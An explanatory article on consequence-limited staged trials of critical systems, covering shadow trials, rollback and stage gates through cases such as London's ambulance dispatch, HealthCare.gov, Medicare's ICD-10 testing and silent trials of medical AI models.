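# Consequence-limited staged trials: testing critical systems live before full deployment

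## What a consequence-limited staged trial is

In a consequence-limited staged trial, operators run a new critical system on real inputs before it takes over, while limiting the harm its errors can do. They loosen those limits in steps as evidence comes in. Electricity markets, health insurers, software companies and hospitals use versions of this method, and developers and regulators have begun to apply it to AI systems.

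Suppose a city wants to replace the software that dispatches its ambulances. The new program takes a caller's address and symptoms, assigns a priority and picks a crew. The city handles 2,000 emergency calls a day. Private companies run the ambulances, and the city fines them when a crew reaches a life-threatening call late. The program has passed every test at the supplier's office, but nobody knows how well it will work under production conditions, meaning the real data, load, timing, connected systems and staff involved in live use.

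The city could switch to the new system all at once. The London Ambulance Service, which answers the capital's emergency medical calls, did roughly that on 8 June 2011. Its new dispatch system, CommandPoint, ran for a few hours, slowed and then failed. Staff worked on paper until they could bring back the old system, CTAK, and some responses came more than three hours late. One patient whose ambulance was delayed died, though Digital Health's *LAS plans for IT go-live and failure* (2012) reported that investigators could not determine whether a faster response would have saved him. The inquiry report, which appears in London Ambulance Service's *Trust Board* (2012), attributed the failure to testing that had missed critical configuration problems. It listed the decision to cut over instead of running both systems in tandem among the contributory factors. London tried again in 2012, this time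 in stages, and its figures can be compared with those of the invented city.

### Four ways to limit the consequences

The city's most cautious option is a shadow trial, also called a silent or open-loop trial, in which it doesn't act on the new program's output. The city feeds the program a copy of every call and records which crew it would have sent, while dispatchers keep using the old software. A wrong choice harms no patient as long as the trial boundary holds. This boundary is the set of technical and legal limits that keep a trial's effects from reaching anyone outside it. The drawback is that the program's choices never affect the situations it has to handle later. If it would have sent crew 12 across the river, crew 12 is still at its station when the next call comes. In a closed-loop trial, the program's output determines where ambulances go.

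A second possibility is a penalty waiver, an advance promise that the city will not fine the ambulance companies for specified errors during the trial. The operator of the Texas electricity market gave participants similar relief in its market trials. Penalties can be large. In its March finance papers, the London Ambulance Service (2012) listed a gross risk of £10.1 million in penalty charges tied to its target for the most urgent calls, although it thought payment unlikely. Its project team had already warned the board that pressure to meet performance targets might delay go-live, when the new system takes over with full consequences. With a waiver, an organisation does not have to schedule its trial around its targets.

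The city can also plan to reverse or compensate for the program's effects. Rollback returns the system to its previous version or state, so the dispatchers go back to the old software. A compensating action makes up for an effect that can't be undone, such as refunding a patient whom the program billed for the wrong journey. Rollback can itself cause delays. When London ended a live run at 11:00 on 7 March 2012, the workload was so high that staff took until 14:00 to restore CTAK, the old dispatch software, which was longer than planned. Managers had told the board in January that the live runs might affect patients because dispatch on paper is slower.

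Finally, the city can keep the trial small or short, using the program in one district or for two hours at night. Software companies do this with canary releases, which go to a small share of users or traffic first and to more only if monitoring finds no fault.

These are four separate choices, and the city can make any of them without the others. It could run a shadow trial on every call for a year, which is neither small nor short. It could run the program live for two hours with every fine still in force, or waive the fines across the whole city with no way back to the old software. The choices do overlap in effect, since an ignored output leaves little to reverse. But the protections differ in kind, and a rough formula shows how. If a trial covers *n* calls, each call has a probability *p* of a serious error, and such an error does harm *s* on average, then

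expected harm = *n* × *p* × *s*.

The trial's exposure, *n*, is the number of cases in which the system could fail. A small trial reduces *n* but not *s*. If the program gives one call in 1,000 a dangerously low priority, the expected number of such errors is two a day across the city, but 0.08 in a two-hour night trial with 80 calls. But a patient whose call gets the wrong priority is in just as much danger during the trial as at any other time. Rollback also reduces *n*, but only after somebody notices the fault. Compensation lowers *s* for a billing error but not for a cardiac arrest. A waiver by itself changes none of the three terms, since it only protects the ambulance company from the fine.

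| Limit | Where the inputs come from | Does the output act? | Who bears a loss | Can anyone undo it? | What the city can learn |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignoring the output | Copies of live calls | No | Nobody, if the trial boundary holds | There is nothing to undo | Whether the program copes with real data and load, and where it disagrees with the dispatchers |
| Waiving penalties | Live calls, or realistic cases that participants submit | It may | The patient, if the output acts; the company escapes the fine | The waiver makes no difference to this | How the companies' staff and systems work with the program, though not how they behave with money at stake |
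| Making effects reversible | Live calls | Yes | The patient until the reversal; the city pays for repairs | The software, yes; the harm, sometimes | What follows from the program's own choices, and whether the way back works |
| Keeping the trial small or short | A slice of live calls | Yes | Patients in that slice, at full severity | Not because the trial is small | Real results for that slice, and little about rare faults or city-wide load |

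### Neighbouring methods

A simulation generates its inputs from a model of the city. The modeller decides how often callers give a wrong address, so the program is tested only against difficulties that somebody thought of. A replay of last Saturday's recorded calls is a borderline case, because the inputs are real but a caller on a recording cannot ring back to ask where the ambulance is. A replay counts as simulation unless dispatchers work through the calls at their own desks with the usual systems connected, in which case it starts to resemble a shadow trial.

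In laboratory testing, the inputs may be perfectly realistic, but testers control the surroundings. London's staff travelled to the supplier's site to try the software before delivery. They also rehearsed the technical cut-over twice in late 2011, a borderline case between laboratory testing and a live trial. Both rehearsals succeeded, but the director of information technology, Peter Suter, told the board that they gave only limited assurance because they could not perfectly reflect the live environment. The link to the Metropolitan Police's dispatch system supports his point. According to the project's risk log, the link had passed end-to-end testing in both directions between the two organisations' production systems. During the third live run, it fell into a loop of repeated messages that used up processor capacity until staff reset the service.

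Randomised trials assign cases to the old or the new treatment by chance, so that a difference in results can be attributed to the treatment. Random assignment does not itself limit harm, so medical trials add separate safeguards. The two methods are easy to combine. If the city tossed a coin each night to decide which program ran until morning, with the old one always on standby, it would be running a randomised trial and a consequence-limited trial at once.

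This method is hardest to distinguish from an ordinary pilot. O'Reilly's *The trial stage*, a chapter from a project-management handbook, describes a stage in which live users try a partially proven solution in its operational environment, to establish that they accept it, that it works there and that it is likely to meet the business objective. A trial can do all this without anyone having considered how bad an error could be. For example, a six-month trial in one district, with no way back to the old software, limits the number of harms because it is small. If the city chose the district to cap the damage and set conditions for stopping, the trial is consequence-limited, though weakly protected. It is an ordinary pilot if the city chose the district only because no other manager was willing to take part.

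### Stages and gates

The usual order is an offline test, a shadow trial, a small live trial and then wider release. The city first runs recorded and invented calls through the program with nothing connected. The program then shadows live calls for some weeks, including weekends. Next it takes over one district at night, with the old software on standby. It then takes on more districts and busier hours until it runs everything. The stages come in this order mostly because a fault found offline takes some of a programmer's time, while the same fault in the live district may kill someone. It therefore makes sense to find as many faults as possible in the safer stages before moving on.

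London's second attempt followed this pattern, with dry runs that included shadowing and then three live runs, each ending with a return to CTAK. The first live run lasted two hours, from 02:30 to 04:30 on 22 February 2012. The second lasted about nine and a half hours and took in 1,300 emergency calls, and the third lasted roughly 24 hours and took in 5,500. Engineers had to modify the software between the second and third runs. When software changes between stages, evidence from an earlier stage applies to the new version only to the extent that the changes were harmless.

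A stage gate is a decision point between stages, where criteria fixed in advance determine whether the trial may go further. For the invented city, a criterion might be that the program sends a crew to the wrong address no more than once in 5,000 shadowed calls. The criteria need to be fixed beforehand because by the end of a stage everyone involved has reasons to want the next one. The money is spent, the staff have trained and a date is set. If there are several measures to choose from, some will have come out well, and people can very easily persuade themselves afterwards that those were the important ones.

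The inquiry into the 2011 failure had found that there were no clear limits for acceptable performance. It recommended that the technical and operational sides sign off acceptance criteria before go-live, and that unacceptable performance should trigger specified actions. So the board approved triggers for the live runs. Staff were to answer 90% of calls within five seconds, processor load was to stay at or below 60%, and hourly performance on the most urgent calls was not to drop more than 20% below the normal level for that time of day. The third run breached every trigger at some point. Processor load passed 80% during the trouble with the police link. The run also exposed five technical faults, one of which gave a few calls the wrong priority.

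The managers running the control room, including senior clinicians, judged that it was safe to continue, and they may well have been right, since a breach lasting an hour is not a collapse. But according to the project's report, the triggers themselves would be reviewed before go-live. The board then gave its approval on the condition that managers resolve each of the five faults, find an acceptable way to mitigate it, or re-grade it to a lower priority (London Ambulance Service, 2012, minutes of 27 March). The last option weakens the condition considerably, because managers could meet it by reclassifying a fault without fixing or mitigating it.

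CommandPoint went live at 3am on 28 March, according to Digital Health's *LAS gets CommandPoint live* (2012). It did not collapse as it had in 2011. But before the Olympics that summer, HSJ's *London Ambulance performance on life threatening calls falls sharply in run up* (2012) reported a dramatic fall in the service's response to life-threatening calls after the new software came in. Demand had also been climbing, so the software may not have been the only cause. The board had been asked in the project's report to acknowledge that call answering and the most urgent responses would suffer after go-live, and it went ahead knowing this. The live runs had given the right warning, but the trial's criteria did not require anyone to act on it.

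### Safety against realism

The more consequences the city removes from a trial, the safer the trial becomes and the less it may resemble real use. No design eliminates this trade-off. The resemblance is called fidelity, which is how closely a trial matches the conditions of full use in the respects that affect failure. If the city ignores the program's output, no crew ever moves on its advice. Waiving the fines takes away one of the companies' reasons to be careful. The program also has the least to do at the hours when a fault would hurt the fewest people. In the invented 80-call night trial, the priority error that affects one call in 1,000 would fail to appear about 92 times in 100.

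London's managers had planned to start all their live runs in the early hours of a Wednesday. In January they proposed moving the third to a Friday, when demand would be higher. Caroline Silver, a board member, supported the change but said the need for a weekend test was obvious and that it worried her nobody had raised it sooner. In the second run, which finished before noon on a weekday, staff answered 91% of calls within five seconds. On the Friday they answered 65% that quickly between 03:40 and midnight, and the figure returned to 91% after midnight. If London had stopped at the quieter runs, it would have gone live without knowing about this drop. To find it, London had to put a busy day's emergency calls through a system that still had five serious faults.

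## What testing the whole chain under real conditions reveals

Different teams usually build and test the parts of a new system separately. Each team checks its part against a written specification and its own assumptions about what the other parts will do. If two teams' assumptions conflict, both parts can pass every test and still fail to work together.

Small error rates also compound. If a case goes through ten parts, and each part independently handles 99% of cases correctly, only about 90% of cases come out right (0.99¹⁰ ≈ 0.904). Anyone who knows the ten rates can work this out in advance. A mismatch between two parts is harder to foresee, because it doesn't appear in the error rate of either. Finding it requires an end-to-end test, which passes a case through the whole chain of systems, organisations and people.

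### How sound parts fail together

HealthCare.gov, the US government's website for buying private health insurance, opened on 1 October 2013. Only six people submitted an application and selected a plan that day. The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), a federal agency, managed the project, and several contractors built the parts. The HHS Office of Inspector General (2017), the watchdog for CMS's parent department, interviewed 86 people to reconstruct what had happened. Its account contains clear examples of mismatched assumptions, overload and bad data.

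The mismatched assumption was about how many people would use the login system. QSSI, the contractor that had developed it to serve several CMS programmes, told the inspectors it hadn't known that every visitor to HealthCare.gov would have to go through it. QSSI had expected people who only wanted to look at plans to use the anonymous shopper tool, without creating an account. CMS postponed that tool shortly before launch, and officials later confirmed that it would have required an account anyway. QSSI had therefore underestimated the capacity it needed, and the login system became a bottleneck as soon as the site opened. Even thorough testing at the load QSSI expected would not have revealed the problem, because that load was too low.

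Other faults do little harm until many people use a system at once. For some operations, the website's software sent its database more than 100 requests when one or two should have been enough. A badly designed data model also made the data in each request about ten times its ideal size. On those figures, a single operation could move about 500 times as much data as it needed. A tester working alone might have noticed only a slow page, but on launch day 250,000 people were using the site at the same time.

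Real records also contain gaps and contradictions that tidy test cases leave out. HealthCare.gov compared what applicants entered about their income, citizenship and family size with records at other agencies, such as the tax service. By February 2014 this had produced 2.9 million inconsistencies, and the system could not resolve about 2.6 million of them. CMS had put off the software for resolving complex inconsistencies until after launch. A trial on real applicants' records would have given CMS some idea of how many cases needed that software, which a test using invented applicants with matching records could not do.

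Staff procedures can fail even when the software works. On 1 October 2015, American clinics and hospitals had to start using a new set of diagnosis codes, called ICD-10, on their bills. Two weeks later, the Medicare contractor CGS Administrators published *Top Five ICD-9 and ICD-10 Code Rejections* (2015), which listed the codes it was rejecting most often. The list included 496 and 25000, which billers had submitted as ICD-10 codes. These are the old ICD-9 codes for chronic lung disease and diabetes, so Medicare's software was right to reject them. Billing clerks had probably kept using the familiar numbers or worked from templates that still contained them. CMS could not have found this by testing its own software, because the error came from the billing office.

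### Medicare's three test weeks

The switch to ICD-10 is a good case study because CMS tested the chain three times beforehand and published figures after launch. Medicare, the federal health insurance programme mainly for older people, pays doctors and hospitals based on claims that contain diagnosis codes. It would reject any claim that used an old code for a service provided on or after 1 October 2015. A bad switch could have left a large part of the American health system unpaid.

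CMS already offered a simpler check, in which a clinic learned only whether Medicare's systems accepted its claim. In the end-to-end testing weeks, Medicare ran the claim through all its checks and sent back a remittance advice, a statement explaining what Medicare would pay. The design appears in CMS's *International Classification of Diseases, Tenth Revision (ICD-10) Limited End-to-end Testing with Submitters* (2015). For each region, the contractors that process Medicare claims chose 50 new testers at random from volunteers. Between five and fifteen of these had to be clearinghouses, firms that forward claims for many providers. Each tester could send up to 50 claims, using the details of up to ten real patients. The contractors copied those patients' eligibility and claims history from the production system into a test region. The claims never reached Medicare's accounting ledger, so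 Medicare made no payments on them.

CMS acknowledged one weak point in the trial's boundary. It warned that a remittance advice might contain health information about patients who weren't in the tester's submission, and it asked testers to report any such leak.

The contractors also had to alter several parts of the chain to make the test possible. Testers in January were billing for services dated October or later, so the contractors switched off the checks that normally stop claims with future dates. Staff assumed that any extra documents a claim required had arrived. The contractors cut the waiting period before payment, normally two weeks by law, to a day at most. For hospital claims, they used trial versions of the software that groups and prices treatments. CMS did not allow those versions into production, so the test did not include the exact software that would price hospital claims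 in October.

| | January | April | July | Live, 1–27 October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 661 | About 875 | About 1,200 | All Medicare billers |
| Claims | 14,929 | 23,138 | 29,286 | 4.6 million a day |
| Accepted | 12,149 (81%) | 20,306 (88%) | 25,646 (87%) | 98% |
| Rejected for an invalid ICD-10 code | 3% | 2% | 1.8% | 0.09% |
| Rejected for an invalid ICD-9 code | 3% | Under 1% | 2.6% | 0.11% |
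| New ICD-10 fault in Medicare's systems | Home-health claims | Inpatient claims | None | CMS reported normal processing |

Twiddy's *CMS says ICD-10 billing system test successful* (2015) reported that CMS attributed most of the rejections to technical errors in the claims, so the 81% acceptance rate is less worrying than it looks for a system that was due to go live in eight months. The breakdown in HIT Consultant's *CMS Reports 81% of ICD-10 Test Claims Accepted* (2015) supports this: about 13% of all the January claims failed for reasons unrelated to the diagnosis codes, such as a wrong provider number or a date outside the range the test allowed.

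The test itself caused many of those failures. Testers had to register their provider and patient numbers weeks in advance, and CMS warned that claims with other numbers would probably not go through. In normal business, a clinic doesn't have to register its patients for a particular week. Testers who came back for a later round had to choose new dates, or Medicare would deny their claims as duplicates. Some rejections were also correct, because testers had submitted errors on purpose to check that Medicare would catch them. The American Academy of Family Physicians (AAFP) pointed out that CMS didn't say how many of the errors were deliberate.

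An invalid diagnosis code was a more useful finding, unless a tester had entered it deliberately. Medicare's software had worked, but the billing office had made a mistake it could easily repeat in October.

The January test found one fault in Medicare's own systems. Medicare mishandled home-health claims for periods of care that began before 1 October and ended after it. DecisionHealth reported that CMS traced the problem to its claims processing software. The fault affected fewer than ten test claims, under 0.4% of the 2,780 claims that Medicare rejected that week. Someone who tested only the old codes before the 1 October changeover and the new codes after it could have missed the fault. CMS corrected the software, and when the January testers resubmitted their claims in April, Medicare processed them properly.

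The April round exposed a different fault. According to CMS's *ICD-10 Medicare FFS End-to-End Testing* (2015), Medicare's systems mishandled certain inpatient claims containing codes exempt from a rule that requires hospitals to report whether a patient already had a condition on admission. CMS fixed this before July, and the July edition recorded no new ICD-10 faults in the claims systems.

The acceptance rate was a poor guide to faults. It rose by more than six percentage points between January and April, although CMS found a new fault in April, and fell slightly in July, when CMS found none. Of the April participants, 329 had also taken part in January and had probably learned how to fill in a test claim, so the rate partly reflected the testers' experience.

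Medicare rejected a much smaller share of claims after launch than in the trials. CMS's *ICD-10 Transition Moves Forward* (2015) reports that 2.0% of claims were rejected for incomplete or invalid information, the same as before the switch, whereas rejection rates in the test weeks were between 12% and 19%. CMS had predicted in July that most of the test errors would not occur with actual claims, and this seems to have been right. The volunteers were probably better prepared than the average billing office, which should have made rejection rates lower in the tests than in live use, but test artefacts evidently had a larger effect.

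The comparison is not exact, because CMS's test results don't make clear whether an "accepted" test claim could still be denied. In October, Medicare also denied 10.1% of the claims it processed, against a usual 10%. The rates for invalid ICD-10 codes are easier to compare, and the live rate was at most a twentieth of the rate in any test week. But CMS also listed a baseline of 0.17% for these errors, which it said it had estimated from the tests, although the rates in the test results were 1.8% to 3%. CMS may have removed the deliberate errors first, but it didn't explain the difference.

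The October figures were also early. George Arges of the American Hospital Association told the association's news service (AHA, 2015) that a claim takes 43 days on average from submission to payment, so nobody could fully assess the switch before mid-November. The first results showed that claims were arriving and passing the initial checks, but much less about whether hospitals would receive the right amounts. The trials had not included real payment either.

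The trials also didn't show how Medicare would cope with a full workload. The three weeks together covered 67,353 claims, about as many as Medicare receives in 21 minutes on average. This mattered less than it would have for a new website, because the existing systems were already handling 4.6 million claims a day. It's also hard to know how much the test weeks contributed to the smooth launch, because CMS had tested its software changes in earlier releases and run a large training campaign. But the test weeks did expose two faults while CMS still had time to correct them.

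### Two launches without a whole-chain test

Two years earlier, CMS had launched HealthCare.gov without ever completing a full end-to-end test, because the parts arrived too late to be put together. By August 2013, CMS's technical staff and its contractors knew they would not finish testing the site's functions before the October launch, but CMS chose to keep the date. One technical official described the launch as a test, and said CMS would fix problems afterwards as it had with Medicare's prescription drug programme.

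The launch had almost none of the protections that make a trial safe. CMS opened the site to 36 states at once, and people needed it to get insurance. CMS had no earlier system to return to. If the site went down, people were to fill in paper applications with help from a call centre.

CMS did test the core of the website at the last moment, on 26 September, and found that it could support far fewer simultaneous users than planned. Officials drove straight to the offices of Terremark, which supplied the computing capacity, and asked the company to double it within 72 hours. Terremark did so, and by 30 September a technical official had told the head of CMS that capacity was no longer a critical problem.

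But visitors had to get through the login system before they reached the core. The login system could not cope when the site opened, so the extra capacity behind it was of little use. The programmers who came to repair the site also had trouble getting past the login, and they saw the core's even worse coding problems only after they had dealt with it. Because one fault can hide another, end-to-end tests should be repeated after each round of repairs, as CMS later did for ICD-10.

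The repairs took about two months. The website was working 42% of the time in early November 2013 and more than 90% by the end of that month. By the end of the first enrolment period, 5.4 million people had selected a plan.

The HHS Office of Inspector General considered end-to-end testing a critical step, but it attributed the breakdown to other problems as well. It gave most weight to the lack of clear leadership, followed by slow policy decisions, poor management of the main contract and a reluctance to hear bad news. *Healthcare.gov* (2014), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, also criticised CMS for ineffective planning and oversight. These problems partly explain the missing test, because a project that is badly behind schedule has no complete system to test.

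Canada's government made a similar mistake with Phoenix, its new payroll system. Phoenix replaced a 40-year-old system that paid 290,000 employees in 101 departments and agencies, according to the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Building and Implementing the Phoenix Pay System* (2018). The department in charge did not test Phoenix as a whole before introducing it, according to a summary of the Canadian findings by NIK, Poland's national audit office. It also did not complete the final testing by pay advisers, who would have to use the system.

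The department had planned a pilot, but in June 2015 the executives running Phoenix cancelled it because the system had major defects in critical functions. They launched Phoenix in February 2016 without the pilot, which is supposed to stop a defective system from going any further.

Part of the reason was money. IT Business' *Auditor general calls Phoenix pay system rollout an ‘incomprehensible failure’* reports that IBM, which was building the system, had estimated the cost at $274 million, while the government had approved $155 million. The department didn't ask for more. In a statement on openparliament.ca, it acknowledged that it had removed or deferred functions, testing and training. It had also eliminated 700 jobs in pay administration, losing much of the expertise it would need when pay went wrong. Employees then had pay problems serious enough that the department apologised to them.

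The Auditor General, Michael Ferguson, reached a conclusion similar to the American one. According to Global News, he called Phoenix "an incomprehensible failure of project management and oversight". His report found that the system was never properly tested before launch, but also that executives had put savings targets ahead of readiness and had misunderstood or ignored the warnings.

### Would a test have made a difference?

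Cases like these are easy to pick once the result is known. An inspector general is unlikely to investigate a project that skips its final test and then runs smoothly. CMS staff knew of projects that had worked out, including an earlier, browse-only version of HealthCare.gov that their department had built in three months and that had run without trouble. Staff later said this success might have led them to underestimate the full site. A handful of well-known cases can therefore show which faults an end-to-end test would have caught, but not how much such a test lowers the chance of a failed launch.

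An engineer could easily have found HealthCare.gov's excessive database requests by submitting one application and counting the requests, perhaps without connecting the other parts. Finding the login bottleneck would have required a test with thousands of simulated visitors entering through the front page. A trial like Medicare's, with a limited number of claims from each volunteer, would probably have missed it. Even a successful test at the planned load would not have shown that the site could handle the launch-day crowd, which was five times as large as officials had anticipated.

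Other faults depended on what users did. The website did not always validate a Social Security number if the applicant entered it at the end of the application instead of the beginning. A tester following a script might never have entered it there, but among thousands of real applicants somebody almost certainly would.

It's less clear that managers would have acted on the results. CMS received 18 documented warnings about HealthCare.gov between July 2011 and July 2013. One consultant's reports went only to technical staff, and another's recommendations went only to senior officials. In July 2013, an early and fairly simple component for creating accounts failed, and CMS found 105 defects in it a week after it was due to launch. CMS responded by cutting features and adding staff, but its leaders didn't formally discuss a delay. Some people on the project believed the law required the website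 to open on 1 October, but it actually required insurance coverage to begin by 1 January. A failed end-to-end test in September would probably have led to another rush of repairs, with the launch date unchanged.

Yet the same officials acted on the capacity test within hours. They had a specific result and a remedy that a contractor could supply before the deadline. The earlier warnings called for changes in leadership and planning, which were much harder to make. Testing early also makes problems easier to fix. CMS had about three months between its ICD-10 rounds and more than two months after the last one, so it could repair what it found without delaying the launch.

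Another test of Phoenix might have added little, because the executives had already seen enough defects to cancel the pilot. The reporting of those defects was the more serious problem. According to IT Business, the deputy minister, the department's most senior official, got no independent evidence that Phoenix wasn't ready. A stage gate would have helped only if someone outside the project team had reported the defects to the deputy minister's office and that office had been willing to postpone the launch.

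## Shadow trials, in which the output is recorded and not used

In a shadow trial, the new system works on ordinary cases as they arrive, so testers don't need specially prepared cases like the claims in Medicare's test weeks. Hospitals run these trials on AI models before doctors see the models' predictions, and usually call them silent trials.

In a shadow trial, the operators copy each live input as it arrives. They run the new system on the copy immediately, because a later run could use records that didn't exist when the decision was due. They store the output where the people making the decisions can't see it. Later, they establish the right answer and compare it with the stored output. Electricity-market operators follow a similar routine in open-loop trials, in which new market software calculates instructions that are not sent to power stations.

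Great Ormond Street Hospital, a children's hospital in London, used this procedure to test a model that predicts how long a heart patient will stay. According to *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology*, the trial covered 1,052 admissions between January and June 2024. The model made its prediction on admission, and researchers later compared it with the actual stay, which was easy to find because hospitals record when patients leave. Hiding the predictions protected the comparison, since a doctor who saw a forecast of ten days might have planned for ten days, making the forecast more likely to come true.

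### Two trials in hospitals

*The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that failed completely in a silent trial at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto. The model was meant to predict from ultrasound images which kidneys would need surgery for hydronephrosis, a swelling of one or both kidneys that occurs when urine doesn't drain properly. In some infants the swelling goes away without treatment, while others have an obstruction that needs surgery. Doctors usually repeat the ultrasound every three to six months for several years, and may order tests that involve radiation, needles and catheters.

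The researchers first tested the model on a random fifth of their original data, where it achieved an AUROC of 0.90. AUROC is the probability that the model scores a randomly chosen obstructed kidney higher than a randomly chosen unobstructed one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

From August to December 2020, the hospital's clinicians treated infants as usual. A separate research team ran the model on the images from each visit and recorded its predictions, which the clinicians never saw. The researchers later collected the decisions about surgery. The trial covered 523 kidneys, 136 of them obstructed, and the AUROC fell to 0.50. At the threshold the team had chosen, the model flagged every kidney as obstructed, including the 387 that were not.

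The team suspected three causes. The infants in the trial were younger, averaging 35 weeks against 61 in the original data. A larger share of the obstructed kidneys were on the right side. The images also looked different. Giving the model each child's age and the side of the kidney helped only slightly. The main cause was that the original images were JPEG files, while the trial's were PNG files. Preparing the new images in the same way as the originals didn't solve the problem, but when the researchers also saved them as JPEGs and read them back in, the AUROC rose to 0.85.

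That figure is weak evidence on its own, because the researchers had used the same kidneys to find the fix. So they retrained the model on both sets of data and ran a second silent trial on new cases. The AUROC was 0.91, or 0.92 when the model used only the images. The model caught more than 90% of obstructed kidneys in every subgroup the team checked, including each sex and each type of ultrasound machine.

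The team could probably have found the format problem with less effort by trying a few of the new files first. If a live model had flagged every child, doctors would have noticed fairly soon, but some infants might have had a painful test before then. Errors that affected only younger infants would have been much harder to catch.

A trial in Boston also found a large drop in performance. Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, tested a system built on large language models that searches clinical notes for six side effects of cancer immunotherapy. It records how severe each one is, whether the treatment caused it and how certain the doctor was. The researchers measured its performance with F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls when a system misses events or reports events that didn't happen. The system scored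 0.92 or 0.93 on old notes for current side effects, depending on the type of label, but 0.72 in a three-month silent trial on 884 new notes. The researchers attributed the drop to changes in how doctors wrote their notes and in the mix of cases.

### Establishing the right answer

Both trials relied on people to supply the right answers. In Toronto, a kidney counted as obstructed if surgeons had operated on it. Kwong and colleagues acknowledge that the decision to operate can depend on the surgeon's judgement, the family's preferences and the guidelines in force. A model could therefore score well by predicting what surgeons do, including any unnecessary operations. Blinding the surgeons at least kept the model from influencing the decisions researchers later used to judge it.

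When experts disagree about a diagnosis from a tissue sample, *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends asking several of them to reach a consensus, ordering further laboratory tests or waiting to see what happens to the patient. Researchers also need to check the human answers. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* (Poursoltan, Boussina and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which AI models and hospital staff extracted the same quality measures from patient records. Human error explained nearly half of the disagreements, so counting every disagreement against the AI would have considerably overstated its error rate.

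Many published trials pay little attention to this step. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 891 articles published between 2015 and 2025, of which 75 met its criteria. The great majority of these reported technical measures, such as AUROC or the share of flagged cases that were correct. Far fewer reported checking the output against the clinical facts where the model was running, and those checks varied widely in thoroughness. The studies also included relatively little about how staff would use the system or whether anyone had consulted the people it would affect. The Toronto team did survey families. Of the 44 who answered, 68% supported using AI in their care, and some of the others worried that it would replace their contact with the doctor.

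Medicine has no formal guidelines for silent trials. Lana Tikhomirov, the review's corresponding author, said in Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) that some trials had focused on measures with no clinical use. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a separate review of how researchers evaluate medical AI after development, also found varied methods and inconsistent terminology. An international group called CANAIRI is now writing guidance. In its founding paper, in *Artificial Intelligence, in context*, McCradden, London and colleagues (2025) argue that silent trials could also test data security, fairness to local patients and how well a system fits into existing work. McCradden, who wants such trials to become mandatory, helped write both the Toronto paper and the review, so some of the people pushing for silent trials already use them.

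### The missing counterfactual

Suppose a hospital is testing an alarm for patients who are about to deteriorate. A patient's outcome is *Y*₀ if nobody responds to the alarm and *Y*₁ if staff do. The alarm is useful if the patient would deteriorate without a response but not with one. In a shadow trial nobody hears the alarm, so the hospital observes *Y*₀. Once the alarm is live and staff respond to it, the hospital observes *Y*₁. If the patient then stays well, the treatment may have worked, or the patient may never have been in danger. In either trial, the hospital cannot observe the same patient's other outcome, called the counterfactual.

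This can make a useful system look bad. Suppose the alarm flags 100 of 1,000 patients, and treatment prevents two thirds of the deteriorations among them.

| | Shadow trial | Live use |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients who deteriorate | 60 of 100 | 20 of 100 |
| Other patients who deteriorate | 18 of 900 | 18 of 900 |
| Share of alarms that seem correct | 60% | 20% |
| Share of deteriorations that the alarm flagged | 77% | 53% |

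The model is the same in both columns, and in live use 40 patients have avoided harm, but both measures of accuracy have fallen. Poursoltan and colleagues warn that such changes can look like drift, in which a model gets worse because patients or records have changed. A hospital that retrained or removed the alarm because of the live figures could be discarding something that worked. Hospitals should therefore measure the alarm's accuracy in the shadow trial, while they can still see what happens when nobody acts on it.

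Even a shadow trial doesn't solve the problem completely, because doctors are still treating patients. A nurse may notice that a patient is getting worse and call for help just as the silent alarm goes off. If the patient recovers, the record will show a false alarm. This will happen more often where the staff are better.

Shadow trial results are harder to judge when a system chooses an action than when it makes a prediction. If a city's new dispatch program picks crew 12 and the dispatcher sends crew 7, the city learns when crew 7 arrived but can only estimate how long crew 12 would have taken.

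Developers of self-driving cars have the same problem with safety monitors, which check the car's planned movements and either allow them or intervene. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, explain how an assessor can judge each decision. If the monitor allowed the plan and nothing else interfered, the assessor can look at what happened next. If the monitor made the car brake, a safe outcome doesn't show that braking was necessary. The assessor has to use data from before the intervention to reconstruct what would have happened without it, usually by simulation.

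They illustrate this with a made-up log. In one entry the car is 23.1 metres from an object and closing at 7.5 metres per second. In the next it is 22.4 metres away and closing at 7.3. In both cases it would reach the object in about 3.1 seconds. The monitor intervenes both times, but only the first intervention is logged as necessary. With cases this close, a small error in the simulation could change which interventions are judged necessary. The simulation also has to predict how other drivers would have reacted. Salako and Muhammad's example has only four errors in 50,000 decisions, so a few wrong judgements could change the monitor's apparent error rate substantially. Their statistical method assumes that these judgements are correct.

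If the hospital showed staff a random half of the alarms, it could compare the two groups of flagged patients and estimate how many deteriorations the alarm prevented. It still could not know what would have happened to a particular patient if staff had seen an alarm that was hidden, or had not seen one that was shown. This would also no longer be a pure shadow trial, because staff would be acting on some of the output.

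### How people respond to the output

A hospital can use a shadow trial to learn how many alarms to expect each day, but not whether doctors will answer them. Shadow trials also cannot directly show whether a system saves time. *High Time for Pathology AI* notes that in tissue diagnosis they can test a system's accuracy, speed and compatibility with the laboratory's data, but not its effect on pathologists' workload.

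The silent trial could not show how staff would use the system, so the Boston researchers ran a separate experiment. They asked 17 clinical research staff to label the side effects in 20 notes, some with the system's help and some without. With help, the median time per note fell from 428 seconds to 242. The odds of a completely correct answer rose by about 45%, although the plausible range ran from almost no improvement to a doubling. Agreement between staff rose much more sharply, from between 0.22 and 0.51 to between 0.82 and 0.85, where 1 is perfect agreement. Accuracy on severity grades showed no clear change. The staff may have agreed more partly because they all saw the same suggestions, including the wrong ones.

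People may also change the information they enter into the system. Doctors who rely on software to find side effects might describe them more briefly in their notes, leaving the software with less information. For this reason, *AI as an intervention* classes a medical AI system as a form of treatment. Researchers can use a silent trial to see how the model behaves on new cases, but they need other methods, ideally a randomised trial, to find out whether patients do better.

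### Agents that act in several steps

The Toronto model made one prediction about each scan, and that prediction did not affect the next infant's scan. An AI agent instead carries out a task through a series of actions, each of which changes the situation it faces next. Qi, Li and colleagues point out in *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) that a minor error early in such a series can lead to serious consequences later. A shadow trial is poorly suited to finding these errors because the agent's actions are not carried out.

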